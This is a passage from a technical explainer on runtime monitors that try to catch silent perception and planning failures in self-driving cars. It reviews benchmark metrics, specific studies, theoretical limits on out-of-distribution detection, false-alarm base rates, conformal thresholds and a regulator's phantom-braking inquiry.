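Several variants replace the single Gaussian. A Gaussian mixture fits several clouds of features instead of one. A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation from the irregular distribution of the features to a standard Gaussian. The monitor uses it to compute how common any new set of features would be in training. A nearest-neighbour monitor measures how far the new features are from the closest stored examples. An autoencoder compresses each image and rebuilds it, and the monitor treats a poor reconstruction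 as a sign of unfamiliar input. Ferreira and colleagues caution that an autoencoder and the network it monitors may learn different features even from the same images. The monitor can then raise alarms for images that cause no errors and miss images that cause them.

### What AUROC and FPR95 hide

Researchers usually summarise a monitor's performance with one or two numbers. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of failures.

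Two hypothetical monitors show how much these numbers can leave out. Monitor A scores 80% of failures above every harmless case and the other 20% no better than chance. Monitor B separates all failures from harmless cases moderately well. Its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with means 1.81 standard deviations apart.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
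| False alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) | 75% | 43% |
| Failures caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 80% | 30% |

The two monitors have the same AUROC because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no car could use. Monitor B has the better FPR95, but a car that reacted to 43% of harmless cases could not drive. At a false alarm rate closer to a usable level, monitor A catches far more failures. FPR95 also doesn't show what the missed 5% of failures have in common, and they could all involve people with carts.

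Both measures usually treat each image separately, so an alarm raised too late for the car to stop counts as a success. Scores on both also depend on whether the researchers set out to catch the system's errors or only unfamiliar inputs.

FPR95 is also easy to misread because some papers on unfamiliar inputs call the familiar images "positive". They set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts at that threshold. An FPR95 of 16% here means that the monitor catches 84% of unfamiliar images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

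### Foundation models as input monitors

A novelty monitor could do better with features from a network trained on far more than driving scenes. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with four vision foundation models, which are large image networks trained on broad collections of pictures. They ran each model on the training images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and fitted several kinds of density model to the features. The monitor then scored new images without access to the driving software.

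The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each monitor accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The first two monitors use a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. One measures the entropy of the network's class probabilities. The other, GradNorm, measures the size of the network's gradients, which indicate how strongly the network would have to change to fit the input. The last monitor combines Grounding DINO, a foundation model trained to find objects from text descriptions, with a normalising flow.

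| Unfamiliar images | Entropy | GradNorm | Grounding DINO with flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road (Lost and Found) | 88% | 43% | 16% |
| Artificial objects added to Cityscapes scenes | 86% | 94% | 2% |
| Dense artificial fog | 90% | 6% | 0% |
| Artificial rain | 86% | 0% | 2% |

GradNorm reacted strongly to changes across the whole image but almost never to an added object. The foundation model did well on both. Its broad training probably helped, because the same architecture trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, accepted 53% of the images with artificial objects.

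The results varied more than the table suggests. In light artificial fog, the Grounding DINO monitor accepted 36% of the images. Among real recordings, it accepted only 2% of night scenes, 4% of snow scenes and 8% of fog scenes, but 35% of rain scenes. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial rain put drops on the camera lens, while the real recordings showed rain only in the scene. The results also depended heavily on the density model. When the monitor used average similarity to the training images instead of a flow, it accepted 83% of the images with artificial objects. A developer must choose such a combination before knowing what the car will meet, so the best result in a benchmark overstates what to expect on the road.

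Each score applies to a whole image, so it cannot show which object is unfamiliar or whether the car needs to avoid it. Keser and colleagues therefore also tested whether the score helps find errors. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India, then kept only the images that the monitor rated most familiar. For one network, the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% on all the images to 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The score therefore helps somewhat in finding errors, but the gain is modest for a filter that rejects three images in four.

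In a longer version of their paper, Keser and colleagues report that the Grounding DINO monitor with a flow accepted almost none of the Indian images at the usual threshold. It would correctly detect that the car had left familiar streets, but it would sound the alarm for nearly every image, including those the network segmented well. They also report using a few familiar and unfamiliar samples to set the threshold, so in practice even this monitor needs some examples of what it is meant to detect.

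### Learning to predict the system's errors

Supervised error predictors try to predict failures directly. Engineers run the driving system on recordings with known answers, mark the frames where it went wrong, and train a small classifier to predict those marks. Researchers call the classifier a probe when its input is a network's internal features. Probes are popular because these features may contain evidence that is missing from the final output, as in the example of the giraffe labelled a horse.

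*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) tests whether this access to the inside of the network is necessary. It covers LaneSegNet, which draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD, an end-to-end planner tested on nuScenes. For each system, it compares novelty scores, probes of the internal features, and classifiers that use only information visible from outside. It then checks whether adding the internal features to the outside information improves the predictions.

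For lane mapping, a frame counted as a failure if the predicted lane lines were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. For VAD, the main test counted a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds. A broader version also counted collisions with other road users that the human driver's path avoided. The outside information for lane mapping was the predicted lanes and their confidence, described by 167 numbers such as length, curvature and the distance between boundaries. For VAD, it was the vehicle's own state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

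| Information used | Lane mapping error | VAD: path deviation or collision | VAD: path deviation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best novelty score | 0.729 | 0.526 | – |
| Internal features, trained probe | 0.780 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
| Outside information, trained classifier | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.890 | 0.917 |

Outside information alone gave the best result in every column. Adding internal features slightly lowered the scores, but the differences could be due to chance. For lane mapping, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Advani and colleagues also tried combining the finished scores of two separate monitors instead of their inputs. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, which could also be due to chance, and barely changed how many failures remained after the monitor rejected the riskiest frames.

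The result depended heavily on the choice of comparison. In the test that included collisions, the probe scored 0.844, higher than vehicle state and command (0.753) or planned path and command (0.815). Only the combination of vehicle state, planned path and command beat the probe, so a study that used either smaller set for comparison would have concluded that internal access was valuable.

Predicting a path's error from the path itself may be partly circular, so the audit repeated the test with failures that depended on information hidden from the outside monitor. When a failure meant touching the edge of the road where the human driver did not, the probe scored 0.780 and the outside monitor 0.818. When it meant passing within 1 metre of another road user, the probe scored 0.705 and the outside monitor 0.703. Both monitors were weakest in this last case, which is the closest to the danger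 for the person with the cart.

Another result shows how an AUROC can overstate a monitor's performance. For errors in the direction of the planned path, the outside monitor scored 0.922, but the driving command alone scored 0.795. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score high by recognising turns. On strongly curved paths, where most of the errors occurred, every monitor performed close to chance.

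The audit did not test any deliberate shift away from the training data. Both systems ran on the standard validation sets of their own datasets, and Advani and colleagues list distribution shifts among the tests still to be done. VAD's novelty score near 0.5 means that ordinary variation in familiar driving did not predict its errors, but the score might rise in an unfamiliar city. The strong classifiers learned from errors in familiar scenes, so the audit does not show whether the same signs precede errors elsewhere. The lane mapping test also left out missed lanes, because it measured only predicted lanes that matched a real one. The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt that internal features add much for familiar data, but it leaves open whether they help detect silent failures outside the training coverage.

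Older results favouring internal access should be interpreted in light of the monitors used for comparison. ThirdEye monitors a lane-keeping network by computing an attention map of how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering. In simulated drives with more than 350 failures, Stocco and colleagues report that it predicted up to 98% of them as much as three seconds ahead. This was 30% more than SelfOracle, a monitor that reconstructs the camera image. But SelfOracle uses only the system's input, while the strongest alternatives to the probes in the audit used its outputs.

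A detector's internal features may still help detect objects that never appear in its output. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that follows a lidar detector's internal activations over several frames to look for signs of a missed object, without changing the detector. Most earlier monitors of this type judged each frame separately, although misses often develop gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a pedestrian.

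### Detecting unfamiliar movement

Input can also be unfamiliar because familiar objects move in unfamiliar ways. A camera monitor would not detect this, so the forecaster needs its own check. This is difficult because nobody can measure a forecast's error until the time it covers has passed.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get around this by testing the network on movement the car has already observed. The existing encoder, which turns past movement into features, receives only the first half of a road user's observed track. A new decoder, trained for this task, forecasts the second half, and the monitor compares the forecast with what the road user did. The monitor then computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the decoder's last internal features would have to change to reduce the error. The length of this gradient is the novelty score.

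The gradient distinguished unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones much better than the forecasting error did. On Shifts, a large set of recorded drives whose test data included cities and kinds of bad weather absent from training, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.71. The size of the forecasting error scored 0.51, about the same as guessing, and the best earlier method, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the network's features, scored 0.57. This test is more relevant than one on familiar data because the shifts in place and weather are real. However, an AUROC of 0.71 means that a random familiar scene outscores a random unfamiliar one 29% of the time.

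In a second test, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another forecaster and treated the removed movements as unfamiliar. The AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, higher than for any other method they tried. But the unfamiliar movements often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what happened on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect training had not converged properly with so much data removed. An alarm in a car set to go off at large gradients would not have gone off for many of these movements, and engineers would need examples of the shift to know in advance whether to set it for large or small gradients.

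The method did best in a simple highway simulator, where it monitored a planner trained by reinforcement learning. On 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision, the score one second before impact had an AUROC of 0.96 at intersections, against 0.68 for the best alternative. At roundabouts the figures were 0.96 and 0.91. Computing the score took about 3 or 4 milliseconds. But a vehicle one second from a crash may already be moving abnormally, which makes it easier to recognise than one that is only in an unfamiliar place. One second is also a short warning, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time and needs 21 metres to stop.

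### Agreement between sensors and over time

Consistency checks look for outputs that cannot all be right, so they do not need a model of what is familiar. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that checks the regions labelled by a camera network against the shapes measured by lidar, and another that runs the same detector on images from two cameras. If the detector finds an object in only one image, it may have missed the object in the other. Checks over time look for objects that appear and disappear between successive frames, or for bounding boxes whose size is implausible at their position.

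These checks can reveal an object that the main detector missed if another sensor or an earlier frame contains it. For example, a ladder that the camera detector misses may still produce lidar points above the road surface. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* examines such disagreements for each detected object and relates them to the object's attributes, instead of averaging performance over a dataset. This could help a monitor identify routine disagreements, such as those over distant objects that only a few lidar pulses hit.

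Comparing camera and lidar output mainly catches errors in geometry. Lidar can confirm that something stands at a certain position, but its points are often too sparse to distinguish a cyclist from a person with a cart. If the camera mislabels the person as a cyclist and the lidar detects an object of roughly that size in the same place, the monitor raises no alarm. A check for consistency over time also misses an error that repeats in every frame.

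### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers can also write down what correct behaviour looks like and check it continuously. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, give this example:

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Under the rule, whenever an object labelled as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence in it must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software can also compute how far the car is from breaking a rule. If a rule sets a minimum distance of 5 metres and the actual distance is 7 metres, the margin is 2 metres.

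Yang and Wang's system, FAME, converts such rules into small programs that read the detector's inputs and outputs. They tested it in CARLA with a camera detector and one rule, which required at least 90% of frames to show a confidence above 0.8 for any object labelled as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, though they calculated that with so few runs the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31 without reporting a problem, and FAME caught 29 of these failures, or 94%. The same kind of calculation gives a range of about 79% to 99% for the true catch rate.

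In one case, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. FAME detected the failure because a tracked object had disappeared without leaving the area. In another case it caught, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detection confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames.

The two missed failures are closer to the cart example. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a further rule, that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it has the true label of every object, which a car on the road lacks.

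Yang and Wang also counted failures with the same rule that the monitor checks. Their detection rate therefore shows that a program using less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time can apply the rule reliably to the detector's output. It does not measure how many dangerous errors the rule covers. For example, the rule would not apply to a pedestrian whom the detector had never labelled as one. Rules are most useful for errors that make the detector's output visibly unstable, but the detector may give the person with the cart a steady, confident and wrong label.

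Monitors that check temporal logic rules have a weak point in the step that converts pixels into terms such as "pedestrian". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, note that this step requires further learned modules, which are often brittle. They instead apply the logic directly to learned image features, so a rule can refer to similarity with example scenes rather than to named objects. They tested this method on robots that handle objects, not on cars, and it still depends on how well the learned features represent something new.

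*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) keeps the named quantities but adds a statistical guarantee. A network estimates from images the margin by which the scene satisfies each part of a rule, and a calibration step on separate data turns these estimates into bounds that hold with a chosen probability. One calibration covers a whole family of rules. In a test with a pedestrian crossing, the bounds over long periods were up to four times tighter than those from a simpler version that estimated only the current values and kept a history of them, but the simpler version did better over short periods. Such guarantees normally assume that new images resemble the calibration data, and an input outside the training coverage may break that assumption.

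### Checks on the planned path

The last chance to catch an error is to check the planned trajectory just before the car follows it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes one established approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets formal limits on safe motion based on positions and speeds. A simple check of this type would reject any plan that brings a car travelling at 50 km/h within its 21-metre stopping distance of a stationary obstacle. The limit comes from physics, so it applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar objects.

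*Argus* (2025) adds a response to such a check. It compares the trajectories of an end-to-end planner with the predicted motion of surrounding road users. If it finds a hazard, it switches control to a simpler planner, built on a standard car-following model, until the danger has passed. This can catch a bad plan even when the end-to-end network is entirely confident in it. However, like the collision checks described earlier, it cannot recognise the danger if perception missed the cart or the predicted motion shows the cart continuing along the road.

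*Drive the Thoughts* instead monitors vision-language-action models that describe the intended manoeuvre in words before they generate a trajectory. It tests whether the description and the trajectory match. This could catch a model that writes "slow down" and then plans to accelerate. But if the model misses the cart, it may write "keep going" and plan exactly that, and the monitor would find no mismatch.

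### Which failures each design could reveal

The designs differ most in the conditions they need to raise an alarm. The table applies each design to the earlier examples of the person with a cart, whom the detector consistently labels a cyclist, and the ladder in the lane, which it draws no box around.

| Monitor | Person with cart, labelled a cyclist | Ladder with no box |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of an object's features | Alarm if the features differ enough from a cyclist's | No score, because there is no object |
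| Novelty of the whole image | Possible, but without locating the person | Possible, but without locating the ladder |
| Trained error predictor | Alarm if this error resembles errors in its training examples | Alarm if its inputs contain signs of missed objects |
| Agreement between sensors | Unlikely, because the sensors agree on the position | Alarm if another sensor detects the ladder |
| Temporal-logic rule on the detector's output | Unlikely while the label and confidence are steady | None, unless the ladder was tracked earlier |
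| Trajectory check | Alarm if the predicted path crosses the car's | Alarm if the check has its own source of obstacles |

No design in the table covers both cases reliably. For the mislabelled person, a monitor has the best chance if it uses features from a network that has learned more than the detector, such as a foundation model. For the ladder, a second sensor or a trajectory check that uses raw lidar is more promising, because it works without prior information about ladders.

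The tests so far are not enough to rank the designs by how many real failures each would catch. Keser and colleagues and De Vita and colleagues used real changes of place and weather, but mostly measured whether the monitor recognised the change, not whether the driving software had made an error. Advani and colleagues measured errors but did not deliberately change the conditions. FAME and ThirdEye were tested on both difficult conditions and failures, but only in simulators. The test of segmentation on Indian streets comes closest to measuring what a ranking would need, and there the best novelty score gave a limited improvement. Ferreira and colleagues also report that when some of them retested several published monitors, the results were unsatisfactory despite good figures in the original papers.

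Monitor designs miss different failures, so developers can combine them. Ferreira and colleagues describe one system that monitors the input with an autoencoder and checks whether detections are plausible in space and time, and another that uses four monitors to supervise a taxiing aircraft. The benefit of combining monitors depends on how independent they are, as it does with ensembles of networks and combinations of sensors. A car that reacts whenever any one monitor raises an alarm will also react to more false alarms.

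## Why is a reliable alarm so hard to build?

Better test scores alone would not make safety monitors reliable. Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, and dangerous ones are so rare that even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones.

### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong answers

A novelty monitor, which flags inputs unlike the training data, is likely to raise an alarm for a billboard with a strange picture, even though the car can safely drive past it. It is likely to raise no alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian on an ordinary-looking street.

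Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, rather than by whether it flags unfamiliar inputs. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is partly arbitrary. When they brightened test photographs by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and at a factor of four it fell to 38%. No particular brightness marks where the images become unfamiliar, but engineers can check each of the classifier's answers against the correct label.

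Researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. In 18 tests on small images, the unfamiliar images showed classes absent from the model's training, so the model was bound to get them wrong. In at least half of these tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the model had classified correctly.

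The share of a model's errors that a novelty detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a model misclassifies 7% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a perfect novelty detector catches 93% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about 13%. Everyday traffic is probably closer to the second case.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that most of these methods measure novelty. A monitor that uses a classifier's features measures whether those features are unusual, and one that uses class probabilities measures how uncertain the choice between known labels is. An unfamiliar object can have ordinary features and receive a confident label, so neither monitor flags it. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and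 trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

They also tested several common replies to this criticism:

- **Add an "unknown" class.** A classifier learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.
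- **Train the model to be unsure about unfamiliar images.** This improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy on distorted images of known classes by more than 10%.
- **Measure epistemic uncertainty.** This uncertainty shrinks as the model sees more familiar data, although the data contain no more information about unknown objects.
- **Use a larger model with broader training.** This helped, but slowly. With the features of the largest model they tried, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC.

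Li and colleagues call that last shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better. Their criticism also applies mainly to monitors that rely on what a model learned from familiar classes, and not to a lidar check for anything that rises above the road. The foundation-model monitor described earlier accepted only 2% of images with artificial objects, which shows that broad training can work well on particular hazards. The paper gives good reason not to expect a general guarantee, but it does not show that such monitors are useless.

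It also points out a conflict between handling changed conditions well and detecting them. A car should keep driving well in drizzle, so its developers train the network to respond to a wet street much as it does to a dry one. The better this works, the harder it is to tell from the network's output that the street is wet.

### What no monitor can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar input of any kind. Here "learnable" means that, with enough examples, the error gets as close as desired to the lowest that the chosen type of model can achieve:

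expected value of [R(A(S)) − lowest possible R] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows

S is a set of n familiar examples, A(S) is the model that algorithm A learns from them, and R is that model's error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar input. The same ε(n) must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

No algorithm can meet this standard without some restriction on the unfamiliar data. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), traces the problem to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. At 60 metres in the dark, a person with a cart may look the same on camera as a cyclist. Whether it is best to raise the alarm depends on how often such an image shows a cart, which can't be learned from recordings without carts.

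Removing the overlap is not enough. Even if no image could belong to both groups, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible under three conditions:

- The type of model has limited capacity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension.
- It can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.
- It is able to flag any given input as unfamiliar.

Common neural networks generally meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and the data do not show whether a gap contains further familiar inputs or new kinds of input.

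This theorem technically does not apply to a car, because a digital camera can produce only a finite number of images. But in the simplest case, with a single familiar class, another theorem then requires a type of model that can represent almost every possible division of those images into familiar and unfamiliar, which no practical network can do.

Learning is possible in more restricted settings. If the familiar data can follow only finitely many distributions, learning is possible exactly when, for each distribution, a single model comes close to the lowest error both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues also report a positive result for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

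Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a simple rule works when familiar and unfamiliar data are guaranteed to be at least a minimum distance apart. The rule accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. They also prove that without a minimum distance or some other restriction, detection can be impossible even when the two groups do not overlap.

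The number of examples needed is a practical obstacle. Suppose the familiar data fill a cube, and each example covers a smaller cube one tenth as wide. Filling the space takes 100 examples with two features and 10 billion with ten. If the size of the familiar region has a known limit, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise, the algorithm still succeeds eventually, but nobody can put an upper limit on the number beforehand. There is also no minimum distance to rely on if a detector's features place the person with the cart among the cyclists.

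All these theorems concern the worst case, so a monitor may still work well on the hazards a car actually meets. Fang and colleagues conclude that different scenarios need different algorithms. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that a monitor detects particular kinds of hazard, but not that it detects everything unfamiliar.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one driving episode in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous episodes and in 5% of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

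P(danger | alarm) = r × d / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

Here r is the share of episodes that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Of a million episodes, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of those. The table shows how many false alarms the monitor also raises.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
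| 5% | about 50,000 | 1 in 530 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

The false alarm rate must fall to about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be real. The tests of foundation models described earlier used a rate of 5%, which is 500 times higher. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change any row.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false ones. Suppose the monitor checks ten frames a second, and its 5% false alarm rate applies to each frame independently. It then raises at least one false alarm in 92% of harmless five-second episodes. If the car reacts only after three alarms in a row, it reacts needlessly in about 0.6% of these episodes, and requiring five in a row lowers that to about 0.001%.

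Waiting for five alarms in a row delays the response by at least 0.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres in that time, which adds about a quarter to its 21-metre stopping distance. If the monitor detects a real danger in 95% of frames, the first five frames all trigger alarms 77% of the time, and otherwise the delay is longer. The monitor may also miss brief signs of trouble, such as the three-frame drop in confidence when a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian in the FAME test.

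Successive frames are also strongly correlated, because a billboard that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. If one harmless episode in 100 contains something that triggers the alarm in every frame, waiting for more frames cannot reduce the false alarm rate below 1%. Only about one alarm in 106 would then be real.

### What needless braking costs

A US inquiry into Tesla cars shows what happens when vehicles react to hazards that are not there. NHTSA (2022) opened it in February 2022 after drivers filed 354 complaints (314 by the agency's later count) about sudden braking. It covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. These are driver-assistance features, so a person was supervising. The inquiry did not cover automatic emergency braking, which is a separate system.

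In a typical complaint described in NHTSA's closing document (2026), the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The agency had received 1,182 complaints about a population of 695,000 vehicles and counted another 25,731 reports from Tesla, some of them duplicates, but it identified no collisions.

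Some of Tesla's data fitted the timing of its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later became rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. In the closing document, it states that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no safety defect exists. Reuters covered the announcement on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

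The complaints to the agency amount to about one for every 590 vehicles. Many events probably went unreported, but even infrequent events can alarm drivers and occupy a regulator for more than four years. The case also suggests that moderate, unnecessary braking does not necessarily cause crashes. However, drivers typically limited the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless taxi has nobody to do this.

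### Blind spots that the monitor shares

A monitor adds little protection if it fails whenever the driving system does. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a monitor fails to notice 5% of those misses. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the vehicle misses 0.05% of pedestrians without raising an alarm. But if a fifth of the detector's misses come from low sun that also blinds the monitor, the figure rises almost fivefold, to 0.24%.

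Separate sensors would help with glare, but the monitor and detector may still share training data, as the networks in an ensemble do. If the monitor also uses the detector's features, any gaps in those features affect every score, so combining several scores may add little. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a feature-based score to one based on class probabilities. The combination helped some models on one set of unfamiliar images but had no clear advantage on two others.

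Tesla's Full Self-Driving has a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the software. NHTSA (2026) investigated collisions in poor visibility in another inquiry, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. It describes the problem as this system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. If such a check relies on the same cameras as the driving software, fog or glare can impair both.

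### Thresholds for conditions that engineers have not recorded

Even a monitor with informative scores needs a threshold, which engineers have to set using data they already have. Suppose they choose a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate in clear weather, where scores for harmless scenes follow a bell curve. If drizzle raises those scores by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 9%. If another change lowers the scores for dangerous scenes, the monitor misses more of them. Hodge and colleagues list less obvious causes of such shifts, including a worn sensor mounting and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

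In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well alarm thresholds transfer to new threats. They tested 24 combinations of image classifier and monitor against nine threats, such as new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold using familiar images alone, or added examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine. Thresholds set without examples of the threat performed worse. This is a serious limitation, because developers who had such examples would normally use them to train the driving model.

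The usual way of choosing the threshold sometimes produced an unusable monitor, too. Dang and colleagues first picked the value with the best F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are real. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image, which would prevent a car from driving at all.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

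Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee to a method described earlier, setting a novelty monitor's threshold on familiar scenes kept out of training. With n such scenes and a tolerable false alarm rate α, engineers sort the scores and set the threshold q at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Then:

P(score of a new scene ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 scenes and a rate of 1%, q is the 990th smallest score. The scores do not have to follow a bell curve, and the network can be of any kind, but the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old scenes and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it does not exceed q.

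Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 scenes. Frames from a single drive cannot simply count as separate scenes, because they resemble one another more than they resemble frames from a new drive. The guarantee also applies only to the average rate, so most of the false alarms could occur at night.

The guarantee does not cover the detection of unfamiliar scenes. Engineers could instead calibrate the threshold on recorded failures, so that the monitor catches at least 95% of similar failures. But a new kind of failure is not exchangeable with the recorded ones, so this guarantee does not cover the failures that are most important to catch.

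Adaptive versions drop the exchangeability assumption and adjust to results as they arrive. In a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, a forecaster draws a region that should contain a road user's future position, and later checks whether it did. It then updates its working error rate a:

new a = old a + γ × (α − miss)

The target rate is α, the step size is γ, and "miss" is 1 if the road user ended up outside the region and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers a and makes the next region larger, and each success makes the next region slightly smaller. With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of 5%, the average miss rate is certain to be within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts, and within 1 point after 10,000. This holds however the traffic or weather changes.

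But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses can come in a row. After 900 successes in a row on an easy road, a has risen from 5% to 50%, and the forecaster sizes the region to contain the true position only half the time. It could then miss 53 times in a row, or for more than five seconds at ten forecasts a second, without breaking the guarantee. The method also needs to learn the true outcome, which is possible for a tracked cyclist but not for a ladder that the car never detects.

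### Does the error affect the planned path?

Many perception errors do not endanger anyone. A car can miss a parked van on a side street and still follow a safe path, so some monitors ignore errors that would not make the current plan dangerous. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate this risk in three steps:

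1. A perception monitor detects a possible failure, for example an obstacle that the radar reports and the camera does not.
2. A scene generator produces plausible alternatives to what the car perceived, such as the same road with the obstacle added.
3. A risk estimator predicts how the traffic will move in both versions and compares the danger to the planned path.

The comparison uses the relative scenario risk:

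P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

A is the danger in the perceived scene, B is the danger in the alternative scene, and θ is the highest acceptable danger. If the perceived road looks safe but 60% of the predicted futures with the added obstacle exceed θ, the relative risk is about 0.6. For a parked van on a side street, it would be close to zero. On 100 simulated perception failures, the method achieved twice the F1 score of the next-best method, but it was too slow to run continuously in a car.

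Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues followed up with *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which introduces SPARQ, a network trained to approximate the slow steps. They removed a road user from recorded scenes, had a planner choose a path through the incomplete scene, and scored that path with the road user restored. SPARQ learned to predict the score from the incomplete scene, the planned path and a hint about what might be missing. It can also suggest a safer path. It runs 42 times a second, with a false alarm rate of 8.1% and a miss rate of 8.5%.

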